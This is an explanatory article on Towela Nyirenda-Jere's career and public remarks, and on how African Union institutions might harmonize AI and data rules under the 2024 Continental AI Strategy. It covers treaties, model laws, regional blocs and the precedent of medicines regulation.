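# Towela Nyirenda-Jere on harmonizing AI governance under the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

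## Who is Towela Nyirenda-Jere, and what is the Continental AI Strategy?

Towela Nyirenda-Jere is a Malawian electrical engineer who spent about fifteen years at what is now the African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD). She worked first on internet governance and later headed a division responsible for infrastructure, energy and digital policy. The Continental AI Strategy is the policy document on artificial intelligence of the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states. Ministers endorsed it in July 2024.

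Nyirenda-Jere's work and the Strategy both address an old problem of African integration. A company in Nairobi that sells an AI system in Lagos, Dakar and Cairo may face different rules in each city, and in some places hardly any. Officials call this fragmentation and propose to fix it through harmonization, which means making national rules similar enough that products, services and data can cross borders without facing conflicting requirements. Nyirenda-Jere's public remarks on the subject deal mainly with data protection, online safety, security and trade.

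### From network engineer to AU official

Nyirenda-Jere has a doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Kansas, where she specialised in networking and telecommunications. She also has a master's degree in contemporary diplomacy, with a focus on internet governance, according to *Dr Towela Nyirenda-Jere*, an undated biography from RUSI, a London defence and security think tank. The two degrees fit her career, which moved from laying networks to negotiating the rules for them.

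Nyirenda-Jere spent the early part of her career in Malawi. She lectured at the University of Malawi, served with the United Nations Volunteers on the Cisco Networking Academy, a training scheme for network technicians, and worked in the private sector installing networks for banks, colleges, universities and the government. These details come from *5Rights speaks to Towela Nyirenda Jere*, an interview from around the start of 2020 by the 5Rights Foundation, a children's digital rights charity. The charity, of which she was then a trustee, introduced her as one of Malawi's first female engineers. Her last post before leaving was Projects Coordinator at the Malawi Polytechnic, a part of the university, according to AfriSIG's *Towela Nyirenda-Jere*. In 2008 she took a year off for leadership training. She later described its main lesson in *A Child is a Child is a Child* as "you must step up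 and be involved."

In 2009 she joined NEPAD, the New Partnership for Africa's Development, whose agency the AU later turned into AUDA-NEPAD. She started in the e-Africa Programme, its task team for information and communication technology. The team covered broadband, skills, applications and "Enabling Environment, Governance and Partnerships", according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Towela Nyirenda Jere*. She first worked on digital skills, then moved towards public policy. As Principal Programme Officer, she worked on the policy, legal and regulatory side of infrastructure.

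Most of what she built in those years was meant to train people and bring them together. According to AfriSIG, the African School on Internet Governance, she co-founded the school, started NEPAD's internet governance programme and helped set up a southern African forum on the subject. She also represented NEPAD among the governments that advise ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, and sat on the advisory group of the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2014 and 2015. iWeek's *Dr. Towela Nyirenda-Jere*, a speaker biography for a South African internet conference, also lists an online internet governance course for African participants and a database of technology experts. She had no power to make rules in any of these posts, but she worked for years alongside the people who did.

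Her later titles at AUDA-NEPAD are hard to put in order because undated biographies still circulate as if they were current. By about 2020 she headed a division that the 5Rights Foundation called the "Economic Division" and RUSI calls the Economic Integration Division. She told the foundation that she wanted to plan digital, transport, energy and water infrastructure together, since many African communities cannot use a network if they have no electricity. *Whatever is the privacy I want in the offline world*, the European Data Protection Supervisor's page for a talk she gave there, gives her title as Head of the Infrastructure, Digitalisation and Energy Division. The Supervisor oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions. This was probably her last title at AUDA-NEPAD, since her next employer described her previous job in nearly the same words. It is unclear whether the agency renamed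 one division or moved her between two.

By then, cybersecurity was a large part of her work. She led a joint project of the AU and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), an international body that helps states build defences against cyberattacks. She also supported the drafting of an African agenda on cyber capacity, which ministers adopted in 2023, according to GFCE's *Dr. Towela Nyirenda Jere*. She sits on the board of the forum's foundation.

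She now works in energy. On 22 October 2024 the Africa-EU Energy Partnership (2024) announced her appointment as Head of its Secretariat, and the post moved from Bonn to Addis Ababa at the same time. The partnership, founded in 2007, is a platform for political dialogue between the two continents. The announcement described her AUDA-NEPAD job as a former one, so she had left the agency by then, about three months after ministers endorsed the AI Strategy and before its implementation period began. She was still signing as Head of Secretariat on 1 December 2025.

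Nyirenda-Jere used that signature on *Access and Industrialization as Drivers for Accelerating Africa's Sustainable Energy Transition* (Nyirenda-Jere, 2025), an article that argues for common rules in electricity. Small local power grids could reach rural communities quickly, she argued, but "regulatory fragmentation and complexity" often stalls them. African institutions were therefore preparing a model regulation to help national regulators standardize licences, tariffs and the terms for connecting to the main grid. She expected this to lower the risk for private investors. Her argument concerns electricity, not AI, though the AU also proposes a template for AI that national authorities can adapt.

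The article carried a disclaimer that the views were her own and not the partnership's. A similar notice on an AUDA-NEPAD (2023) briefing note for heads of state said that the findings of the agency's staff do not necessarily reflect its views. Her interviews are not statements of AU policy, and her personal views can't be inferred from that policy.

### Who can bind whom in the African Union

Five kinds of actor matter for AI policy, and readers used to the European Union will tend to overrate the central ones. The European Commission can propose regulations that apply directly in every member state once the EU's legislators adopt them, but the AU Commission has no such route. As the AU's secretariat, it drafts continental policy, organises consultations and represents the organisation. Its drafts go to committees of specialised ministers and then to the Executive Council, made up of ministers,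 usually foreign ministers, from all member states. The Council can endorse a policy and give the Commission further work. Its endorsement of a strategy is a political commitment and does not change national law.

AUDA-NEPAD works alongside the Commission, but its job is to help states and regional blocs carry out AU programmes. A conference listing on Sessionize describes it as the AU's technical body, with its own legal personality under a statute, and traces that status to decisions of July 2018 and July 2019. Legal personality allows an agency to sign contracts and manage donors' money, but gives it no authority over governments. When Nyirenda-Jere ran a division there, states could decline any expertise, template or place in a project she offered.

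The AU recognises eight regional economic communities, which operate between the continental and national levels. They include SADC in southern Africa and ECOWAS in west Africa. Their legal powers vary. ECOWAS can adopt acts that bind its members, which makes it in some respects a stronger legislator than the AU. Other communities rely largely on protocols that each member has to ratify, or on model laws, which are template statutes that no one is obliged to adopt.

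Member states decide whether AU rules and policies apply to them. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and a continental policy takes effect when a government turns it into national law or policy, a step AU officials call domestication. The treaty route is slow. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention, its treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, in 2014, but it entered into force only on 8 June 2023.

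### How the AU wrote the Strategy

The AU took the quicker route for AI. The process began in 2019 in Sharm El Sheikh, when the ministers responsible for communication and technology asked for a working group on AI to study a common African stance, a continental framework for building skills and a think tank to assess joint projects. In November 2023, their successors approved a conceptual framework in Addis Ababa. The Executive Council also endorsed it and told the AU Commission to speed up work on a full strategy. Online consultations followed in April 2024, and the Council adopted the strategy at its session in Accra on 18–19 July 2024. The AU went from approved framework to adopted strategy in eight months, while the Malabo Convention took nine years to come into force.

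Amani Abou-Zeid, then the AU Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy, led the work on the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), according to its acknowledgements. Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy officer at the Commission, coordinated the technical team. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, gave technical support, and its influence is visible in the text, which repeatedly recommends UNESCO's guidance and assessment tools. The acknowledgements also list officials from five of the eight regional communities: ECOWAS, SADC, the East African Community, and the blocs for central Africa and for eastern and southern Africa.

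The listed contributors include three AUDA-NEPAD staff, Lukovi Seke, Kudakwashe Dandajena and Mercy Fomundam, but not Nyirenda-Jere. She heads a division and her remit includes digital policy, so she may have commented on drafts within the agency, but nothing in the acknowledgements supports crediting her with any part of the text.

### What the Strategy contains

The Continental AI Strategy's executive summary lists five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, above all in agriculture, health, education, public services and climate adaptation; addressing risks; building capabilities (electricity, broadband, computing power, data and skills); fostering regional and international cooperation; and stimulating investment. The body of the document adds a sixth, "an inclusive governance and regulatory framework". The discrepancy is probably an editing matter, since the summary treats governance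 as part of addressing risk and also makes it the first of fifteen action areas. Regulation is one of several concerns, and much of the document is about what Africa lacks in order to build and use AI at all.

The strategy's economic case is weaker than its figures suggest. The African Union cites an estimate from the consultancy PwC that AI could be worth as much as $1.5 trillion to Africa, or 6% of the continent's GDP. But elsewhere in the document it puts the combined GDP of its member states at about $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion equal to 44%. The two percentages cannot both be right for the same year. The Continental AI Strategy concedes that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking.

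The Strategy sets out a "multi-tiered" approach to governance, with work at national, regional and continental levels. States should first apply and amend their existing laws, including those on data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection, competition, intellectual property and access to information. They should then look for gaps, such as protection for platform workers, standards for public purchases of AI systems, and approval of AI as a medical device. The next steps are national AI strategies, which governments should write in open consultation, and tools for assessing how AI systems affect people. African-led research should run alongside all of this and test whether the rules work. The resulting regulation should be "risk-based", meaning stricter where a system can do more harm.

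Beginning with existing law is sensible for states with few specialists and little money, because an existing data protection authority can act sooner than a new AI regulator. But if each government begins by amending its own statutes, any differences between those statutes will carry over into the new AI rules, making harmonization harder. The Strategy also has provisions that support harmonization. It calls for model AI legislation that states can adapt to their needs, and for a regional instrument on moving data across borders for AI, in line with the Malabo Convention and the AU's Data Policy Framework, its 2022 guidance on how states should govern data. How much these models harmonize national laws depends on how much each state changes them.

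There was little AI policy to harmonize when the ministers met in Accra. An annex lists six states with stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Kenya, South Africa and Uganda were addressing AI alongside other new technologies. Most governments had yet to start, which can be seen as a weakness. It was also an opportunity, because a state without an AI policy can adopt a common one without first undoing its own.

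The Strategy's timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, 2025 and 2026, the AU and its members are to set up governance frameworks, write national strategies and raise money. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. The AU plans to track progress with an index of each country's readiness for AI and a public dashboard, which can embarrass a slow government but not compel it to act. The text leaves member states with "the ultimate and critical responsibility" for domestication, and in the foreword Abou-Zeid could only "urge" them to hurry. A company that ignores the Strategy breaks no law unless a state has written the relevant part into national law.

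### AUDA-NEPAD's own work on AI

AUDA-NEPAD had meanwhile been producing its own AI policy papers through the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies, a group of experts that advises on new technology. In 2021 the panel and the agency published *AI for Africa*, a report on AI's place in development. It discussed fears of job losses and ways to create work by using AI in farming, health care, finance, transport, water management and mining. It also covered skills, infrastructure, research, regulation and partnerships, much the same topics as the Strategy three years later. This work continued with a white paper and a draft roadmap on AI, and then a roadmap dated February 2025, seven months after the Accra session.

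The two lines of work overlap in subject and partly in people. AUDA-NEPAD staff served on the task force that guided the Strategy, and the Strategy lists the 2021 report among earlier regional initiatives. But the Executive Council had assigned the writing of a continental strategy to the Commission, and the ministers adopted the Commission's text. The Strategy therefore sets out what the AU's members have jointly endorsed on AI. The panel's papers are expert advice on the same questions from AUDA-NEPAD, whose task is to help governments act on the answers.

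## What has she said about common digital and AI rules?

Nyirenda-Jere's main argument about digital rules is that African countries will struggle to trade online unless they protect personal data and make transactions secure. She was discussing the digital economy in general when she made this argument, around the start of 2020. Her other statements cover related matters, such as the right to privacy online and the cost of aligning neighbouring countries' regulations.

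### Harmonization in the 2015 report

Her earliest findable statement on the subject is in *Internet development and Internet governance in Africa* (Nyirenda-Jere and Biru, 2015), a survey she wrote with Tesfaye Biru in May 2015 for the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes internet access and open standards. She was working on policy and regulation at the NEPAD agency at the time. They treated harmonization as useful but expensive, and warned against expecting too much of it.

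One of their examples was fibre-optic cable. Most internet traffic between African countries then travelled through Europe or the US over costly international links, so exchanging traffic with a neighbour could save money. Paratus Telecom, a Namibian provider, reported needing 200 megabits per second less international bandwidth after it connected to an exchange in South Africa. But a company doing this might have to arrange carrier services separately on each side of the border, under different licences and membership rules. The two countries might also have to harmonize their regulations before anyone could lay fibre between them, and Nyirenda-Jere and Biru called that harmonization "very costly".

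In 2006, members of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, from Europe, the Middle East and Africa agreed to move television to digital broadcasting, most of them by June 2015. By December 2014, only Tanzania, Rwanda and Mauritius had switched off their analogue signals, and close to 80% of African countries were going to miss the deadline. Countries that missed it stood to lose their protection against interference from neighbours' signals. Nyirenda-Jere and Biru blamed the delays on the cost of transmitters, televisions and decoders, as well as weak regulation, slow coordination of frequencies across borders and the lack of agreed regional standards for set-top boxes.

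Nyirenda-Jere and Biru were just as cautious about law. They described the Malabo Convention, then a year old, as an attempt to harmonize legislation on electronic transactions, personal data and cybercrime. For it to work, states would also need national cybersecurity laws, teams to respond to computer attacks, and public awareness campaigns about the risks. At the time, only 14 countries had privacy frameworks or planned to enact them, and fewer than ten had a cybersecurity policy or strategy. Cybercrime, they wrote, "cannot be defeated by any law or convention alone". They preferred cooperation among governments, companies, engineers and civil society, with problems settled as close as possible to where they arise, which is far from a call for a continental regulator. But because Biru co-wrote the survey and the Internet Society published it, it is weak evidence of what Nyirenda-Jere would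 prefer.

### Why trade needs data protection

Around the start of 2020, the 5Rights Foundation interviewed Nyirenda-Jere, then head of AUDA-NEPAD's economic division, about children. It asked what she wanted African policymakers to work towards that year, and much of her answer was about trade.

She started from a goal governments already had, to increase trade within Africa and with the rest of the world. If she could not be sure that an online transaction was safe, she said, "that will affect my ability to trade in the digital space". Governments therefore had to secure transactions, which made data protection "a very big issue" alongside cybersecurity. Many of the people coming online to buy and sell are young, so protecting them is part of the same task. She wanted policymakers to see that cybersecurity, privacy, data protection and trade are connected, and not to think anyone was asking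 them to secure the digital space "for the sake of it".

Nyirenda-Jere repeated the argument, often word for word, in her undated essay for the charity. There she also demanded that African leaders secure privacy and safety for young people so that they could benefit fully from being online.

The argument gives trade and finance ministries a reason to care about data protection. In the interview, she said that rights had become politicised in Africa, citing the Arab Spring, and that governments did not know what to do when young people agitated for change. Such governments may be more open to an argument about trade than to one about rights, although she did not make that connection herself.

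The weakest step in her argument is from secure transactions to data protection. She pointed to rising spam, hacking and identity theft, but gave no evidence that they were holding trade back. M-Pesa, the Kenyan service for sending money by phone, had over 15 million customers by 2015, four years before Kenya passed its Data Protection Act. Nyirenda-Jere and Biru reported in their own survey that 14% of Africans received money by phone, against a world average of 3%. People will evidently transact without a data protection law if they trust the company running the service. Her argument is stronger for trade across borders, where a Kenyan customer may know nothing about a seller in Senegal and have no practical way of suing that seller.

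The argument also leaves open whether the rules have to be common, because every state could protect data well and still do it differently. The Egyptian official Suzanne El Akabaoui explained in *Her Data,Her Policies* (2024), a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, that Egypt's 2020 data protection law relies on licences, which the authority grants after reviewing how companies handle personal data. A Kenyan company that met strict rules at home might still have to go through that process. Nyirenda-Jere's argument supports harmonization only with the added premise that differences between rules are themselves a barrier to trade.

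Other people have linked common data rules to trade. CIPESA, a digital rights organisation based in Uganda, cites African guidelines from 2024 that treat harmonized data governance as a way to make digital trade secure and inclusive. In *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, Makumbirofa, Akello and Omar call such flows vital to the continent's digital economy and assess how well existing rules fit the African Continental Free Trade Area.

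Security and trade can also conflict. A government that fears foreign surveillance may order companies to keep data inside the country, which blocks the data flows that trade depends on. *Data and AI in Africa*, a 2025 set of teaching slides by Magege, Odufuwa and colleagues, argues that strict rules like this can even make data less secure, because they concentrate it in a few data centres. Nyirenda-Jere did not say how she would handle such a conflict.

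### Access, language and culture

Nyirenda-Jere said African governments had neglected data protection because they were trying to catch up. They concentrated on getting people online at a price they could afford, and discussed data protection less than other regions did. She called policymaking "more of a reactive process than proactive", and added in the essay that technology tends to advance too fast for policy to keep up.

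The Gambia is an example of the neglect, though the delay there seems to have had little to do with the speed of technology. A Gambian participant in the 2024 IGF session said that the country had drafted a data protection bill in 2019 and was still waiting for it five years later. A proposal to amend the law on female genital mutilation had put the country in uproar for a week or two, but data protection had caused no such concern among students, academics or civil society.

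She also wanted more content in African languages. Because of colonial rule, schools and businesses in many countries use English or French, while people talk to each other in their own languages. She argued that if young people can't create content in those languages, or don't learn to value it, what they find online will always be biased towards other languages. The 2015 survey cited an estimate that only 2.75% of web pages aimed at people in sub-Saharan Africa used indigenous languages. Harmonized rules would do little to change this without people and money to produce the content.

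Her remarks on culture raise a harder problem for common rules. In African culture, she said, "a child is a child is a child", and children have rights only as far as their parents are willing to grant them. Parents do not have the same control online, so children are caught between two worlds. She asked how to balance the two and left the question open. This matters for harmonization because anyone writing a common rule on, say, the age at which children can consent to data collection has to assume something about who decides for them. A rule written for European families may fit African families badly. But she spoke of a single African culture, and families in Tunis and Lilongwe may also disagree about who decides.

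### Privacy online and offline

Nyirenda-Jere also gave a talk for the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), probably towards the end of her time at AUDA-NEPAD. Its title states her claim that she should have the same privacy online as she wants offline. The EDPS page for the talk has no date or transcript, so there is no written record of her reasons.

The UN General Assembly had already affirmed in December 2013 that people have the same rights online as offline, including the right to privacy, and Nyirenda-Jere and Biru cited that resolution in their survey. But this principle is hard to reconcile with Nyirenda-Jere's remarks on children. If a child's privacy at home depends on what the parents allow, equal privacy online could mean more control for parents and no extra protection from companies. The principle could also produce different rules in countries with different expectations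 of privacy, so it is not enough to harmonize them.

### Her record on AI

Nyirenda-Jere has made no known public statement on the Continental AI Strategy, the EU AI Act, the harmonization of AI rules or which AU institutions should oversee them. Her move to the energy partnership soon after ministers endorsed the Strategy is probably part of the reason. Her RUSI and GFCE biographies describe her as an adviser to the Global Cyber Alliance, an internet security organisation, and a founding member of the Network of African Women in Cybersecurity, but mention no work on AI.

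Other people have spoken on AI and data for AUDA-NEPAD. In *AI for Good in Africa*, a speech given a month after the Strategy's endorsement, Bekele-Thomas (2024), the agency's chief executive, asked her audience to imagine a unified digital infrastructure that let information and ideas flow across borders. Christelle Onana, a senior policy analyst at the agency, moderated the 2024 IGF session. Onana said harmonization "may be an ideal concept", but that work was under way to align policies regionally and across the continent. Nyirenda-Jere does not speak in the session's transcript. Onana also moderated IGF's *Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa's Digital Economy* (2025), whose participants included Barbara Glover, an AI policy specialist.

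The internet governance school that Nyirenda-Jere co-founded lists a session on data and AI governance in its programme, apparently without her (AfriSIG, 2025). The session has an unnamed co-presenter from AUDA-NEPAD, an agency she had left the year before. Slides on the same subject by Magege and five colleagues do not list her as an author. Neither source is evidence of what she thinks about AI.

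### Does the trade argument work for AI?

Nyirenda-Jere has not publicly applied her trade argument to AI, so applying it here is an inference. The argument works well when AI is a service sold across a border. For example, a lender in Lagos might use a credit-scoring system run by a company in Nairobi, sending applicants' incomes and phone records to Kenya and getting scores back. The lender needs to know that nobody will steal or misuse the data, and the company needs to know that Nigerian law lets the data leave. If the two countries' rules conflict, the sale may fall through even though the software works.

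Data protection law will also probably be one of the main tools African authorities use to regulate AI. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Akana and King'ori expect it to play a key role. There are already signs that national approaches could diverge. When Kenya's data protection authority drafted guidance on AI, CIPESA objected that the draft cited only national laws and warned that this risked inconsistent regulation, because AI in Kenya operates within a wider regional and international framework.

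The trade argument is much less useful against bias. The company in Nairobi could encrypt every file, obey both countries' privacy laws and still score women lower than men with the same income, because its system had learned from past loans that went mostly to men. The transaction would be secure, and the lender might be satisfied, since the women who lose out are not a party to the sale. Victor Asila, a data scientist at a telecommunications company, told the 2024 IGF session that practitioners audit algorithms and balance their data to prevent such bias, and warned that a leak of gender data could do serious harm. Privacy and fairness can conflict, because a company that tests for bias may need sensitive data that privacy rules discourage it from collecting.

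Her argument has even less to do with labour and safety. Secure transactions do not help a clerk whose job the software replaces or a patient whose scan it misreads. One could add that buyers have to trust the product as well as the transaction, so common safety tests would also help trade. That seems reasonable for medical software, since hospitals want accurate results. It does not work for jobs, because an employer who buys software to cut staff will not see the lost jobs as a defect.

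Her remarks on language may be more useful here. A system trained mainly on English and French text tends to work less well in Chichewa, even if the data is transferred securely. Magege and colleagues list access to high-quality, representative African data among the Strategy's priorities. Common rules could help, since people speak Chichewa in Malawi, Zambia and Mozambique, and researchers in all three countries could pool their recordings if the law allowed it.

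## How could AU institutions turn the Strategy into common rules?

AU officials supply the premise missing from Nyirenda-Jere's trade argument, which is that differing national rules are a barrier to trade. In *Statement by H.E. Amb. Selma Malika Haddadi* (2025), a speech at the Nasdaq exchange in New York, the deputy chairperson of the AU Commission said that fragmented policies and standards create "barriers instead of bridges". She argued that they limit cross-border cooperation and keep African companies from reaching the continent's whole digital market, which the AU wants to unify by 2030.

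Suppose a Nairobi company sells software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and that legal advice, testing and paperwork for approval cost it $40,000 per country, or $200,000 for five countries. If all five accepted one common file and each charged $5,000 for local checks, the total would fall to $65,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why separate national rules hurt small countries more than large ones. A company that expects to earn $300,000 in Nigeria and $25,000 in Malawi would pay for approval in Nigeria and skip Malawi. With a common file, adding Malawi would cost only $5,000, so the company could profit from entering. Separate rules also hurt small companies more, since a multinational can spread the same legal costs over far more sales.

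Haddadi did not estimate what fragmentation costs, and differing laws are only part of its cause. Africa has over 130 digital payment systems, and more than 100 of them cannot communicate with each other, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025), a report on a session the AU held in June 2025. Identical payment laws in every country would not be enough to connect these systems, because their owners would also have to agree on technical standards and be willing to let competitors in.

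### What the Strategy asks of whom

The Strategy's call for action gives the AU Commission seven tasks, including writing a five-year implementation plan that allows for differences between states, organising African-led research on AI's risks, finding money, and holding an annual conference on AI safety and security. Member states are to write national strategies, train and keep specialists, and develop regulation for advanced AI systems. The call also addresses companies and donors, but it has no list of tasks for AUDA-NEPAD or the regional blocs.

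The text describes their roles elsewhere, in vaguer terms. The regional blocs are to help governments find gaps in their laws and encourage investment in AI. The AU's "implementing agencies", which include AUDA-NEPAD, are to help carry out the Strategy once their own staff are trained.

The African Union has not assigned several of the jobs that matter most for harmonization: drafting the model legislation, the regional instrument on data transfers and the standards for government purchases of AI, and setting up an independent ethics board to review proposals for large new AI systems. It also does not specify what happens if the board objects to a proposal. The list of tasks for states does not include aligning their rules with each other, so a government could complete every item and still have laws that conflict with its neighbours'.

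### How each instrument takes effect

A treaty is formally the strongest instrument because it binds the states that ratify it, but the Malabo Convention took nine years to reach the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force. Digital Watch gives the June 2025 total as both 17 and "14-17". The more likely figure is 17, since 14 would have been too few for the treaty to take effect, and even 17 is under a third of the AU's members. South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia had not ratified, so the treaty did not cover some of the continent's largest digital markets.

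Ratification may have been slow partly because the convention covers electronic transactions, personal data and cybercrime together, so a government with doubts about one subject may hold back from all three. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa also have their own data protection laws and would gain little at home by ratifying. If an AI treaty were adopted in 2027 and took as long as the Malabo Convention, it would take effect in 2036, six years after the Strategy's timetable ends. The Commission has proposed a committee to find out what is stopping states from ratifying, along with model laws to make adoption easier.

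A model law has no such threshold and takes effect in each country as soon as that country's parliament passes it. But parliaments can change the text, so countries may end up with different versions. The value of a model law for trade depends on whether parliaments leave unchanged the provisions that affect companies working across borders, such as definitions, required documents and conditions for sending data abroad.

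Policy frameworks are even easier to adopt, but they have less force. Ministries can start using the AU's Data Policy Framework without a vote in parliament, and they can also ignore it.

A trade protocol also needs ratification, but it has a means of enforcement that the other instruments lack, because the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) has a procedure for disputes between states. If Nigeria had accepted the Digital Trade Protocol and then blocked Kenyan software in breach of it, Kenya could bring a complaint. The Nairobi company could not, so it would have to persuade its government to act. Because the protocol is about market access, it is better suited to removing a conflicting rule than to deciding how safe medical software should be.

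The least formal instrument is technical help, and AUDA-NEPAD provides much of it. Outside experts advise a ministry or regional bloc while it writes its rules, and if they also advise its neighbours, the drafts may be similar. In September 2026, AUDA-NEPAD and several partners finished a round of consultations and training on a data governance framework for ECCAS, the central African bloc, according to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *ECA and partners advance ECCAS regional data governance framework* (2026).

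The South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, concluded from a mapping study that Africa had made substantial progress on a "layered digital rulebook". But it warned that national strategies, AU frameworks and AfCFTA rules would add to the fragmentation unless they were consistent with each other.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The Strategy's action plan was still a draft in late October 2026, two months before the first phase was due to end. Nigerdiaspora's *Libreville accueille la 6e session du Comité technique spécialisé* (2026) reports that the plan was on the agenda when the AU's technology and communication ministers met in Libreville, Gabon, that month, along with a financing plan and guidelines on AI governance and regulation. The guidelines are the closest the continent has come to common AI rules.

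L'Union's *Gabon Digital Week* reported that the session adopted a Libreville Declaration and that about fifteen ministers attended. That is just over a quarter of the AU's members, though other states may have sent officials. The ministers called for faster work on existing digital commitments. Romero Rams (2026) wrote in *África demanda acelerar implementación de compromisos digitales* that Lerato Mataboge, now the AU's infrastructure and energy commissioner, urged states to cooperate on data governance, digital identity and cross-border payments. None of the press reports made clear whether the ministers approved the AI guidelines.

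The Commission's work on data is further along. In December 2025 it took three draft frameworks to a four-day validation workshop in Addis Ababa, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AU Advances Continental Data Governance Frameworks to Accelerate Digital Single Market* (2025). One sets common categories for sensitive and critical data, another covers cross-border transfers, and the third is a strategy for opening up public data. The categories have to come first, because Kenya and Nigeria cannot apply the same transfer rule to a patient's X-ray if only one of them treats it as sensitive.

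Validation is an early stage, at which experts and officials settle a text before the AU's policy organs consider it. The three frameworks still needed formal adoption after the workshop. *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reported that the same was true of a continental health data framework that member states validated in October 2026. This framework could matter directly to the X-ray company because it is meant to guide national laws and allow secure sharing of health data.

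The regional blocs are developing their own AI strategies without waiting for the continental texts. SADC's secretariat is working on a strategy and a regulatory framework for southern Africa, according to ITWeb's *Southern Africa advances AI governance*. That work had just begun in June 2026, Daily News' *Sadc develops regional AI strategy* (2026) reported. By November, the East African Community's ministers were considering a draft AI strategy, Whitehead (2026) reported in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*.

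Other groups have formed outside the blocs. In July 2026 the advocacy organisation Niyel announced an AI governance framework shared by six French-speaking west African countries, according to Whitehead's *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (2026). Six countries can agree faster than 55, but they may later have to reconcile their text with the AU's.

The Pan-African Parliament, an AU assembly with advisory powers, plans its own model law on cybersecurity and AI, building on the Malabo Convention. Its president, Fortune Charumbira, said at a conference in Nairobi that work would begin "shortly". He also called for African control over sensitive data, especially health and humanitarian data. If the model law implemented this by requiring storage inside each country, it would hinder the transfers that the Commission's framework is meant to allow. And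 if the Commission goes ahead with its own templates for AI and for Malabo, a ministry drafting an AI bill could have three AU texts to choose from.

### The medicines precedent

AUDA-NEPAD has helped harmonize regulation before. Under its African Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation programme, the average time to register a medicine in the East African Community fell from 2–3 years to under 12 months, according to West in *Call for swift action on African economic integration from AUDA-NEPAD*.

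A manufacturer that wanted to sell a malaria drug in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda used to apply separately in each country, and three authorities evaluated the same trial data. In a joint review, the manufacturer prepares one file in a common format. Assessors from several national authorities evaluate it together, send the manufacturer a single list of questions, and may also inspect the factory as a team. They then make a joint recommendation, but each national authority decides under its own law whether to register the drug.

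The reported fall is large but uncertain, because West's article, which covers an event for the agency's 25th anniversary, gives no source or dates for the figures. It is unclear whether the twelve months end with the joint recommendation or when the last country registers the drug, which can be much later. Extra staff and better computer systems may also have shortened the wait. Still, joint review would plausibly save time, since it removes repeated work.

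East African regulators began working together in 2012, before the AU endorsed a model law on medical products in 2016 and adopted a treaty creating an African Medicines Agency in 2019. The treaty entered into force in 2021, less than three years after its adoption, while the Malabo Convention took nine years. The Covid-19 pandemic probably made governments act faster, but their regulators also had years of experience with the kind of cooperation the treaty would give a legal basis. No similar cooperation preceded the Malabo Convention.

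This model would be easiest to copy for the X-ray software. The company could submit one file describing how it trained the system, which patients it tested it on and how often it missed the disease. Few African regulators can afford a specialist in medical AI, and a joint team would let them share one.

A tablet stays the same after approval and from one country to the next, but medical software changes with every update, and its accuracy can drop when a clinic uses an older X-ray machine or sees patients unlike those in the training data. Reviewers would have to agree which updates need a new application, and each country would need some local testing. This work would use up part of the time saved.

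Joint review would not speed up the release of most other AI. Companies accept joint review of medicines because they cannot legally sell a drug without registration, and registration used to involve a long wait. A company selling a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications usually needs no prior approval, so joint review would add a delay. Medicines regulators also share well-established tests of quality and safety, but there is no comparable agreement on when a hiring tool is fair or how far the police may use facial recognition. The medicines model therefore suits AI in fields that already require a licence, such as health and perhaps banking, but is a poor fit for AI in general.

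### Obstacles and replies

The most obvious objection is that no government has to follow the Strategy. The medicines programme shows that voluntary cooperation can work when everyone gains. Regulators save effort, companies save money and patients get drugs sooner. Voluntary cooperation is much less promising where a rule would restrain the government itself. A state that wants to use facial recognition to watch its opponents gains nothing by adopting a common limit on surveillance, even if it is offered a model law and technical help.

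Weak follow-up makes this worse. Henriette Esterhuysen, an organiser of the internet governance school that Nyirenda-Jere co-founded, told the AU session in June 2025 that African forums produce excellent recommendations but "we don't go back to them and see if we are actually implementing". Participants proposed annual monitoring reports and asked that ministers adopt forum declarations as formal resolutions. Both are worth doing and would take few resources, though someone would still need to check whether the resolutions were implemented.

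States also differ greatly in what they can carry out. Mactar Seck of the UN Economic Commission for Africa told the same session that only 38% of Africans were online at the end of 2024, one percentage point more than a year before. Some governments already have data protection authorities and AI policies, and others have neither. In the Strategy, the AU responds by adapting its support to each country. Sharing experts is a better response because it helps the weakest authorities most. Even with a joint team, someone in Lilongwe still has to take the complaint when the software misses a case of tuberculosis. The few well-staffed authorities might also write most of the assessments and leave the others to sign them.

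A participant at the June session warned that if the many organisations offering to help with harmonization each bring their own framework, neighbouring countries may end up with rules that "do not speak to each other". Tanzania, for example, belongs to both SADC and the East African Community and could soon have two regional AI strategies as well as the continental one. Some organisations do coordinate, as in central Africa, but a firmer solution would be for the Commission to publish one set of definitions and for the blocs to copy them word for word. The Commission could do this without new powers, but the blocs would have to agree, and those that have already written their own texts may be reluctant to reopen them.

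Funding may be AUDA-NEPAD's hardest problem. West reported that its chief executive, Nardos Bekele-Thomas, said 90% of the agency's funding comes from global development funds. She complained that states expect the agency to support eight regional blocs and more than fifty countries without paying for it: "You cannot build institutions if you cannot fund it." Aid budgets are also shrinking, a problem that Tobias Thiel of GIZ, the German development agency, raised at the June session. The Commission's representative replied that African governments and companies would have to contribute more.

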